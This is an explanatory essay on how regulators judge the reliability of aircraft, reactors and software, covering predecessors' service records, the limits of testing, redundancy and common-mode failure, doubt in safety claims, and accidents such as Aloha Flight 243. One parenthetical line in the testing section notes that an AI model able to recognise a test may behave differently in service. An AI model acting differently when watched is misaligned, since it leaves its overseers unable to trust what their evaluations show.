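# Judging a new system by its predecessors' service record

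## What does it mean to certify a system on its predecessors' record?

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product is fit for use. Aircraft, reactors and medical devices are normally certified before they enter service. Part of the finding concerns reliability, meaning how often the product will fail. Because the product has no service record yet, the regulator must estimate its reliability from analysis (tests, models and calculations) or from the record of older products in the same line. The reasoning behind the second approach is that a cautious revision of a proven design should perform about as well as the original.

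Suppose a manufacturer asks an aviation regulator to approve a new engine control unit, the computer that meters fuel to a jet engine. The unit has two channels, and either can run the engine alone. To make the case by calculation, engineers first estimate from bench tests that each channel will fail about once in 100,000 hours. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the loss of the whole unit back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion.

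But failures are often not independent. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) gives the example of a twin-engined aircraft on which one engine fails and the crew then shuts down the good one. Analysts add a term to the calculation for such common-mode failures. If one channel failure in a hundred also disables the other channel, the chance of losing both rises to about one in five million per hour, two thousand times the first answer. The result now depends on that one-in-a-hundred figure, for which the engineers may have little evidence. John Downer, who works in science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, argued in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that regulators' reasoning about redundancy, the use of backups such as a second channel, is ambiguous in ways that lead to imperfect predictions.

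To judge a new unit by its predecessor's record, the regulator looks at how often the old unit failed in service. Say the old unit has flown 50 million hours and has lost both channels ten times. That is one failure in five million hours, and nobody had to guess how often one channel's failure causes the other's, because the ten failures include every such case that occurred, foreseen or not. The new unit keeps the old architecture and nearly all of the software, but has a different processor because the supplier has stopped making the old one. The regulator asks whether the new processor could do any harm and whether the unit will fly on the same sort of aircraft. If satisfied on both points, it expects about the same failure rate as before. The remaining doubt is about the new processor, because the 50 million hours were flown without it.

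### The terms and their origin

Predictive assessment means judging a new system's reliability from tests, models and calculations done before it enters service. Actuarial assessment means judging it from how earlier, similar systems performed in service, much as a life insurer prices a policy from the deaths of earlier policyholders. An earlier system is called a predecessor, and its service record is the hours, flights, miles or uses it has accumulated and the failures observed during them.

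Engineers express reliability in two main ways. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, flight, mile or other unit of use, and it suits equipment that runs continuously, such as the control unit. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a single occasion when it is needed, and it is more useful for equipment such as a reactor's emergency cooling system, which may stand idle for years. Both figures depend on operating conditions, meaning the situations that arise in use and how often each occurs. For example, an engine on short routes goes through far more take-offs per thousand hours than the same engine on ocean crossings.

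In civil aviation, the approval is usually a type certificate, which a regulator grants to an aircraft design rather than a single aircraft. Before issuing one, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirms that safety-critical systems meet its regulations, principally Part 25 for large airframes and Part 33 for engines (Downer 2009, *Watching the Watchmaker*).

The contrast between the two kinds of assessment comes from Downer's work on technologies that must almost never fail. His book *Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessment of such a technology, because tests and models have inherent limits, and that jetliners nonetheless appear to achieve reliabilities that those limits should put out of reach. An earlier article with M. V. Ramana of the University of British Columbia draws the distinction directly. In most engineering,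 wrote Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, reliability is "an actuarial property of systems": experts count how often a system fails in operation and extrapolate. With reactors they cannot. They must work out the failure rate from their understanding of how the reactor functions, combining failure data on components with models of how the components will interact under predicted conditions. (Psychologists also contrast "actuarial" with "clinical" prediction, but they mean a statistical formula as against an expert's judgement, which is a different matter.)

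Downer and Ramana are referring to the system's own actuarial record. A system still awaiting approval has none, so its maker has to use a predecessor's record and argue that the two systems are sufficiently alike.

Downer and Ramana also point out a problem with predictive claims. An expert might be 99.9999999 percent certain that a reactor will not fail over some period, but only 80 percent certain that this number is correct. They call such a statement almost nonsensical, since the second figure should already be part of the first. A 20 percent chance that the analysis is wrong far outweighs the one-in-a-billion chance of failure it predicts. With enough service data, the failure rate can be separated from confidence in the analysis, because the observed frequency of failure does not depend on how well anyone understands the machine.

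### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument from a predecessor's record runs as follows.

1. The record is long enough to reveal the failures that matter.
2. The record captures failures and near misses fully.
3. The engineers understand the changes, and none of the changes makes the system worse.
4. The new system will meet the same operating conditions as the old one.

Therefore the new system's reliability will be similar to the old one's.

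An engineer who extrapolates from a system's own record already needs premises 1, 2 and 4. Extrapolating from another system's record also requires premise 3.

The rarer the feared failure, the longer the service record needed to show that it is rare enough. A National Academies discussion of reactor risk, written before 2000, applies this to core melts, using 1,500 reactor-years of experience. If the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of getting through 1,500 without one would be no more than 22 percent (e^−1.5), so one could say with 78 percent confidence that the true rate was lower. If 500 reactors ran until 2000 without another melt, one could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one per 3,000 reactor-years. Downer and Ramana report that the manufacturer Westinghouse calculated a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ core melts per reactor-year for its AP1000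 reactor, or about one in 2.4 million reactor-years. That is roughly 800 times lower than the bound that the projected record would have supported. Westinghouse's figure may be right, but the industry's experience is far too short to confirm it.

A thin record can also make a design look worse than it is. The DC-10 airliner had a string of prominent accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, which gave it a reputation for unreliability on grounds that Downer considers statistically questionable. Airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and few bought its successor, the MD-11, although the newer aircraft was highly regarded. Buyers seem to have judged the MD-11 by a small number of DC-10 accidents, without any regulator's involvement.

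Premise 2 concerns what gets recorded. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening tore out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. A record of only fatal accidents would omit that flight, yet inspectors reportedly later found badly bolted panels on other aircraft. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes jetliners' reliability partly to costly research into failures and near misses, and to a willingness to accept findings of fault, which organisations naturally resist. A manufacturer that hides or dismisses its near misses will have a cleaner but less informative record.

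The data are also often spread across several places. The Flight Safety Foundation thought that the databases kept by governments and private organisations could be used to evaluate whole aircraft models as well as fleets and single systems. It thought that combining them would give more precise results, but only after considerable progress in standardisation. This work also needs funding long after the approval. A National Academies committee told the FAA's certification service to match its budget and staffing to its priorities, and listed the continuing safety of aircraft in service first among them and certification last.

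Premise 3 is difficult partly because regulators can demand more scrutiny for a "new" design than for a "light modification" of an old one but, as Downer points out, can never perfectly define a light modification. They may also lack the knowledge to judge one. The FAA deputises engineers employed by the manufacturers to oversee tests and calculations on its behalf. According to Downer, an internal review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough. The branches that dealt with advanced computer systems delegated the most, an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, while those in less innovative fields such as aircraft structures delegated the least. The regulator was therefore least able to determine for itself that a change was harmless where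 a design had changed most.

A design change can be an improvement and still make the record of earlier designs less useful as evidence. In an emergency, conventional reactors rely on networks of pumps, pipes and valves that need electricity. The AP1000's passive system uses a water tank in the roof. If normal cooling stops, valves open, water falls onto the hot steel vessel below, and evaporation and rising air carry the heat away, for up to 72 hours under ideal conditions. Fukushima, where floodwater disabled the generators, shows the advantage of this design. But the industry's decades of experience were with pumps. Although that experience was never enough to demonstrate the required reliability statistically, as Downer and Ramana acknowledge, it had taught engineers a good deal about how pumped systems behave. They call the AP1000 "inescapably more conceptual than other reactors" and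 cite France's nuclear safety institute, which holds that passive systems are harder to assess.

Changes in how a company builds a product also fall under premise 3. If the door panel lacked its bolts, as early reports suggested, the fault lay in manufacture or maintenance. A type certificate covers the design, and a good design record offers limited reassurance if manufacturing practices have since changed.

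Operating conditions, the subject of premise 4, can change while the machine stays the same. A former Pentagon budget officer recalls in Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* that the C-141 transport's maintenance budget was cut three years in a row, and that the share of aircraft ready to fly fell each year. Readiness is a looser measure than failure rate, but the decline suggests that reliability depends on maintenance as well as design. Flying speeds can also change. The FAA tests engines by firing birds into them at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at take-off and landing. An airline pilots' association objected that aircraft were increasingly flying faster than that at low altitude. The agency replied that a faster bird would stress the fan blades less, which the pilots doubted. Downer uses the dispute to show how much judgement goes into a test. Any claim that the next decade's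 flights will resemble the last decade's requires the same judgement.

Strong evidence for one premise does not make up for weak evidence for another. An additional 50 million hours of service from the old control unit would give a more precise estimate of its failure rate but no information about the new processor.

The argument from a predecessor's record does not always favour the manufacturer. The Vermont Yankee nuclear plant was similar in design to the reactors lost at Fukushima in March 2011. The state of Vermont wanted the ageing plant closed when its licence expired in 2012. The operator sued in April 2011, pointing out that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had just renewed the licence for twenty years. In 2013 an appeals court found for the operator because only the commission could decide on reactor safety. The court did not decide whether the plant was safe. Still, Downer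 and Ramana think governments more widely tend to treat Fukushima and Chernobyl as one-offs with little bearing on other reactors. An industry that dismisses accidents in this way is poorly placed to cite the rest of its record as evidence of safety.

### What real approvals rest on

Almost all approvals combine prediction with evidence from service records. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes this combination in airliner development. Designers study the shortcomings of earlier models in service, including delays, heavy maintenance and accidents. They then take four to five years to go from the decision to build to certification, with extensive ground and flight testing. The FAA may impose special conditions beyond the regulations in force at the time of application, in response to either new technology or significant service experience. The NTSB, the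 US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that assessment must continue after the type certificate is issued, and that decisions about derivatives of certificated aircraft must consider operational data and service history.

Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments* recounts how accidents and incidents influenced the development of the system safety assessment, aviation's standard method for calculating the probability of dangerous failures. That method now guides the design of electric air taxis, a new class of aircraft with few close predecessors. Some engineers would also like computer models to replace many of the individual flight and ground tests needed for a type certificate, an approach called certification by analysis. Aerospace America found that the FAA had accepted this approach only to a limited extent.

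Certification also relies on trust in the people doing the work. Downer writes that aviation insiders widely accept that an aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe, and concludes that the FAA in practice assesses the engineers who build aircraft more than the aircraft themselves. This is also a kind of track record, but it belongs to a firm and its staff and is weak evidence of a particular machine's failure rate.

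Approvals nearly always combine these methods, and one way to see how much an approval depends on each is to consider what would remain without it. The AP1000's figure of one core melt in 2.4 million years depends on calculations, because no comparable reactor had a history that could support it. For the control unit, removing its predecessor's 50 million hours would leave an estimate anywhere between one failure in ten billion hours and one in five million, depending on an assumption about common-mode failures that nobody can check in advance. With those hours but without the tests on the new processor, the regulator would have a well-founded failure rate only for a unit that the manufacturer no longer makes.

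## Why can tests and models not establish very high reliability on their own?

Regulators commonly require that a critical system on a jetliner cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Engineers call reliability of this order ultrahigh because no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate it. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so the total risk is higher.

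### Testing for long enough

The most direct way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the system and wait. Suppose it fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it survives T hours is then e^(−λT). An engineer who wants to rule out a rate of λ or worse runs the system for T hours and accepts it only if nothing fails. A system whose true rate is exactly λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of passing by luck, and a worse system has a smaller chance. Setting that chance equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence the engineer wants, and solving for T gives:

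T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers must run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. That is about 342,000 years for a single unit, and testing a thousand units at once would still take 342 years. If one of them fails, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then repair the fault, they are testing a different system, and they need a long failure-free run just to be sure that the repair did no harm.

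The formula applies to both demands and miles. A reactor protection system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 successful test demands, which a laboratory can run. But a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate near one death per 100 million miles, according to a RAND calculation that Strigini (2021) cites.

Also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. That one failure would also be weak evidence. If the tester stops at the first failure and sets the pass mark to reject a good system only 5 percent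 of the time, a system ten times worse will pass more than half the time.

Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs every second, so a test can hardly run faster than the flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system with one input a day, testing could establish the same level of reliability in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that engineers can now simulate very long test campaigns. But the results then depend on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each answer was right, and either could be wrong.

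A shorter run does provide some evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, they find that the program's chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 10, a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000, and a one in eleven chance of surviving another 10,000. A clean run is therefore good evidence only about a much shorter period. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more.

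An observer with good prior reasons to trust a program would get better odds that it will keep working. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test it for only 1,000 hours must already more or less believe it will last a million hours to conclude that it probably will. They concede that statisticians can disagree about how to represent complete ignorance, but no choice of representation would make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

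Most programs fail during testing, and their developers fix them and continue testing. Reliability growth models use the lengthening intervals between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Further testing brings smaller improvements because developers first fix the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause them. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair histories of six experimental programs and estimated that exposing just the last fault keeping a program from its reliability target would take from 45,000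 to 680,000 years.

Even these figures depend on the tests being independent, so that every success counts as new evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops that assumption and takes the most cautious view compatible with what an assessor believes beforehand. Confidence in the target then grows slowly with each failure-free test, reaches a peak and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because closely related tests would produce a very long run of successes even from a poor system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies an exception for software simple enough that it may contain no faults. In its example, an assessor is 70 percent sure that a reactor protection system is fault-free, and further successes cannot eventually undermine confidence.

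### Whether the test resembles service

A test is useful only so far as it reproduces what matters in real use, which engineers call representativeness. In the seemingly simple bird-strike test, engineers fire birds into a running jet engine. They can wreck only a limited number of engines, so the FAA tries to make each shot as severe as any the engine is likely to meet. Downer describes how the agency specifies the birds' mass, number, speed and point of impact, and how each choice rests on a contestable judgement.

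The mass and number of birds used in an engine test depend on which birds the engine is likely to ingest in service, a prediction that partly requires ornithology. An engine designed for birds of under four pounds is poorly suited to ingesting a 20-pound swan.

The FAA defended a speed of 200 knots because of how a spinning fan cuts up a bird. Each blade takes a slice, and the stress on the blade depends on the slice's mass and the angle at which it hits. The agency argued that 200 knots gives the heaviest slice at the worst angle. The pilots doubted this and made the seemingly commonsense objection that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet.

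The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. On most modern engines the critical quantity is the stress on the leading edge of a fan blade, but FAA guidance from 2001 lists several alternatives. A heavier or faster bird may shift the greatest stress to the root of the blade. Some blades have braces part of the way along that can ride over one another, and a wide blade without braces may twist far enough to strike the next one. The weakest point therefore depends on the birds' speed and mass, but engineers also need to know the weakest point to choose the worst speed and mass.

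Bird strikes are at least a matter of physical stress. If a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold nine, and designers of physical structures use this continuity to build in a margin. Software has no equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that programs fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events, so that success on one input says little about its neighbours. Nor could they find any reliable way to translate a program's reliability from one setting to another, even though operating systems were known to fail at very different rates at different sites. (An AI model that can recognise a test presents a further difficulty, since it may behave differently in service.)

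### Multiplying small probabilities

Redundancy appears to offer a way around the limits of testing. To show that one channel of an engine control unit fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, a laboratory needs 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred units can accumulate in about four months. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities then gives one in ten billion for the pair. Downer argues that redundancy became central to regulation because it lets engineers calculate reliabilities far beyond what they could observe in a laboratory.

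Engineers can multiply the two channels' failure probabilities together only if one channel's failure makes the other's no more likely. Otherwise, they must multiply the first channel's failure probability by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, which may be much higher than the second's overall failure probability.

On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash clogged all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they failed one after another. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed safely at Jakarta. A 747 can fly on one engine. According to Downer, the industry had considered the loss of all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. If each engine had one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given flight, multiplication would put the chance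 of losing all four at one in ten million billion. That figure could be correct for four unrelated failures, but it would not apply to an ash cloud that reached every engine.

Failures can also spread from one part to another. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. Downer uses an invented example to show that an extra backup can make an aircraft less safe. In the example, each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. A twin-engined aircraft would then be lost on about 2.8 percent of flights and a four-engined one on about 3.9 percent, because the extra engines cause more losses through explosions than they prevent through backup power. Boeing made a similar case for its twin-engined 777, with far smaller probabilities.

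The problem is clearest in software, because identical copies of a program contain identical faults. In 1996, a number grew too large for the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket. The computer shut down and handed over to an identical backup, which failed in the same way a few milliseconds later. The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and use the majority answer.

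In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently. As Butler and Finelli recount, the experiment used 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs. Had their failures been independent, two average versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Coincident failures were much more common than they would have been under independence, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the finding, though some debated the credibility of such experiments.

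One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that each version gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong, and that no version errs on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though the teams did not copy each other and the versions do not affect each other. Separate versions did improve reliability in the experiments, but by much less than independence would imply.

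Butler and Finelli show how much depends on the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. They consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The versions run once per second, with a majority vote after every run. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

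Testing the three versions together would not establish whether they fail independently either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a more than 90 percent chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and estimate the system's failure rate at less than 1/300 of its true value.

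### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The calculations may also contain an unnoticed mistake. Downer and Ramana objected to experts who quote a tiny chance of failure and then, separately, admit to some doubt about the number. Strigini (2025) combined the chance of failure with the doubt about it in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a June 2025 talk to a workshop of IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of dependable computing researchers.

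He asked his audience to imagine that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, as their makers claimed, and that the other 10 percent turn out much worse, with one accident in 100. A passenger who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the makers improved their claim a hundredfold, to one accident in a billion flights, without making it more trustworthy, the answer would still be one in 1,000.

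Strigini's figures are hypothetical, and a one-in-ten chance that an airliner will crash once every hundred flights is a pessimistic assumption. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, think that when safety claims are wrong, the error is usually not very dangerous. In their milder example, an assessor is 99 percent sure of a rate of one in a billion and certain that the true rate is no worse than one in 1,000. The risk still comes out at about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Because the result depends so heavily on how often claims are wrong and by how much, they want companies and regulators to study both in past claims.

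### What proofs and backup claims add

Engineers who rely on analysis can fairly reply that their methods remove many faults, whether or not anyone can quantify the result. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each part of a design could fail and trace the consequences, which often exposes a weak point while it is still easy to correct. A formal proof can show that a program has some property for every possible input, which is more than any test could cover. For instance, it can show that two processes will never lock up, each waiting for the other. Engineers then assemble this evidence into a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

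Proofs also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people and proof software make mistakes, and that a proof concerns a formal description, which may not match the machine or the world around it. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proven property turned out to be false. They also thought that proofs and careful development were better suited to supporting a different kind of claim, about the probability that a program contains no faults at all. A fault-free program never fails, however long it runs, so reasonable confidence that a program has no faults can support a strong prediction that testing alone could not.

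DO-178B, aviation's software standard at the time, prescribed good development practice but set no figure for the probability of software error, because its drafters judged that no available method gave a trustworthy one. Littlewood and Strigini objected that systems still had to have a very low failure probability, yet were certified by a method that was admittedly insufficient to show it. Defenders of the standard cited their work in reply, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators are right not to demand a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini answered that engineers who disagree about which practices give the best assurance are disagreeing about how often certified systems will fail, and cannot settle that without probabilities.

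A developer's past successes give only limited confidence that a new product will be ultra-reliable. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, and an assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12. For n successes in n attempts the formula is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which assumes that the new product is comparable to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. They had more confidence in improving a physical product in small steps, with enough service between steps to produce a convincing record. Even then, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. They also noted that in some large software systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make matters worse as better.

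Strigini's calculation suggests a more modest use for analysis, which is to limit the risk if the main claim is wrong. An engineer might say that even if the argument for one accident in 10 million flights contained a mistake, other facts about the design would still keep the rate below one in 10,000. Strigini calls this a backup claim. If the backup claim is certain, the risk to the passenger falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. If it is only 90 percent sure, and the worst case should it fail is one accident in 100 flights, the risk is about one in 9,000. Such evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were beyond doubt, but Strigini notes that regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, conclude that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve what an assessor may claim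 during early operation.

Designers can also design a system so that no single program needs ultrahigh reliability. A 1991 draft of British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must get it from a separate safety system, and the designers then face the problem of independence again.

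Safe operation gradually removes the remaining doubt. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80 percent confident that a system will fail no more than once in 100,000 missions. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the assessor may put the risk on the next one at no more than about one in 10,000, even after allowing for the chance that the original claim was wrong. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby uses the same reasoning to explain why aircraft certification works as well as it does. A new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the regulator needs confidence in the first six months or so of flying rather than in a billion hours. Flight tests, together with strong prior grounds for thinking the software fault-free, can justify that confidence. If nothing goes wrong, the first six months then help justify confidence in the next six,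 when more aircraft are flying. If something does go wrong, the regulator can ground the fleet until engineers have fixed it, as happened with the Boeing 787.

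## Why does the record of past jetliners say something about the next one?

Airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. In *Book Review*, a discussion of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer calculates that the same rate today would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. No test could have shown in advance that airliners would become as safe as they are. Downer attributes their safety to the industry learning from failures in service and keeping its designs similar enough for the lessons to carry over to each new model.

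### How service makes aircraft safer

Engineers first test and calculate what they can, which removes most of the faults that would appear often. The remaining faults are mainly those that nobody thought to look for. For example, an unusual climate may corrode a part, or an obscure combination of inputs may crash a computer. Downer calls the pursuit of such faults a "march of nines", because each step adds a nine to a figure like 99.99 percent. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand whatever is likely to happen to it in that time. To reduce failures to once in 100,000 hours, they must also understand events ten times as rare. An airliner's critical systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours.

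A large fleet encounters rare events during ordinary flying. If a hazard arises once in 10 million flight hours, a test programme of 5,000 hours has a 1 in 2,000 chance of encountering it. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year will encounter it roughly every three years.

Investigators must then work out what happened. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a paper by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, largely NASA engineers, describes how openly aviation does this. Everyone in the industry would suffer from a repeat, so manufacturers and airlines help the investigators, who routinely publish details such as flight-recorder traces. Engineers did not learn that certification had to treat ice and water separately until after ice stopped both engines of TACA Flight 110. Another accident revealed a range of temperatures in which water in the fuel causes serious trouble.

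When an accident reveals a fault, engineers correct it across the fleet, and the next model inherits the correction. Suppose a new airliner has twenty hidden faults, each of which will cause an accident once in 10 million hours. Together they cause one every 500,000 hours. If engineers correct each fault the first time it causes an accident, almost none will be left after 100 million hours and about twenty accidents. A successor that keeps the corrected design and adds one such fault will have an accident about once in 10 million hours, while a completely new design with twenty new faults will have one every 500,000 hours. Real faults differ in frequency and repairs can add new ones, so actual progress is less regular.

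*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) summarises Downer's account as two mechanisms: "recursive practice", by which he means many flight hours, and design stability, or changing a proven design slowly. Downer calls the resulting strategy "innovative restraint". In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process" (quoted in Downer, 2010, *Anatomy of a Disaster*). On this account, an old record counts in a new aircraft's favour only to the extent that the new aircraft still contains the corrected design.

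### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is an accident that contradicted both theory and tests. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 left Hilo for a short flight between Hawaiian islands. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. Clarabelle Lansing, the senior flight attendant, fell from the aircraft and died. The pilots still had control and landed at Kahului. The accident injured 65 people, eight of them seriously.

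Engineers already knew that the skin of some early 737s was prone to cracking, but they weren't very worried. Fatigue cracks, which form as metal is repeatedly loaded and unloaded, were supposed to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. If inspectors missed one, the design of the skin was supposed to limit the damage. Reinforcing bands called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares. A crack that reached a strap would change direction, so the skin would flap open around one square and let the air out gently. For extra safety, the design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. Boeing expected the largest ruptures to come from a broken engine blade slicing through the cabin wall.

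Boeing had tested these beliefs. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended, with holes shorter than 40 inches. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its design life, and found no major cracks. Later they acquired and tested an old airframe, which performed as they had calculated.

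The damage they had missed began with the glue. Boeing bonded the overlapping aluminium sheets of early 737s with an epoxy on refrigerated tape. The bond could be weak if the tape was so cold that it gathered condensation or so warm that it began to set early. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water got between the sheets where the bond had failed, corroded the metal and forced the sheets apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes.

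Engineers knew about such cracks, which they call multiple site damage. They did not think a single crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections, but many small cracks along a row of rivets could abruptly join into one too long for the tear straps to contain.

The fatigue test could not have revealed this because it was designed as if only the number of pressurisations mattered. Boeing had tested a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent its life on short flights through warm, salty air, with defective bonding. Even the old airframe that Boeing tested later was properly bonded and had not operated in Hawaii. Downer points out that a fully representative test would have needed hundreds or thousands of aircraft, with every combination of climate and manufacturing flaw, and would have run for decades.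 In practice, only an airline fleet in service comes close to such a test.

After the accident, engineers revised their beliefs about fatigue, tear straps and the life of a fuselage. Maintenance had relied on a calculated safe life for the structure, but now puts more emphasis on how cracks grow and how much damage the structure can tolerate. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had been no other accident like it.

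The official investigation, by the NTSB, put more of the blame on people and called Aloha's maintenance programme deficient. The airline protested that it had complied with the FAA's requirements and that its practices were not unusual. If the NTSB was right, better inspections might have prevented the accident without any new understanding of metal. Downer replies that inspectors could see the cracks without knowing what they meant. He also mentions a competing theory of how the fuselage broke up, and says that his wider argument does not depend on Aloha. Poor maintenance may well have contributed, but it does not explain why the tear straps, which were designed to contain a rupture if inspections fell short, failed to do so.

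### Why new designs are riskier

Downer calls an accident "epistemic" (in his later work, a "rational accident") if it results from a belief that was reasonable but wrong. He contrasts this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults happen to coincide. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system, the backup valves were closed, a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown this, and a relief valve failed while its indicator gave a false reading. That exact sequence would probably never happen again, and engineers learned little about valves from it.

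A mistaken belief about metal, by contrast, affects every aircraft whose design relies on it. If the Aloha 737 had not failed, another of similar age probably would have soon afterwards. The clearest example of a repeated failure is the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One crashed into the sea in 1954, and investigators could not determine the cause. Four months later another broke up for the same reason. The authorities then halted flights, investigators recovered the wreckage, and engineers learned that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows. Finding the cause of an epistemic accident can therefore prevent several more.

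Downer argues that such accidents are more likely in highly innovative designs, because engineers have to rely more on theory and less on experience. McCormick and colleagues give a practical reason to agree. Engineers look for hazards by going through a design piece by piece and asking "what if?", so they miss any hazard that none of them can conceive of. Perrow, by contrast, listed new materials among the reasons modern aircraft are safe. These views can both be right, because a new material may be stronger than the old one and still fail in ways nobody has seen.

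Concorde and composite airframes both test the argument, and Downer discusses them in a chapter of his book on design stability. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound and had few useful predecessors. *Aircraft System Safety* (Bond, 2006) discusses it as a test case in the origins of safety analysis. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until July 2000, when an 18-inch strip of titanium on a Paris runway set off a chain of failures that killed 113 people (*When Systems Fracture*, Harvard Magazine).

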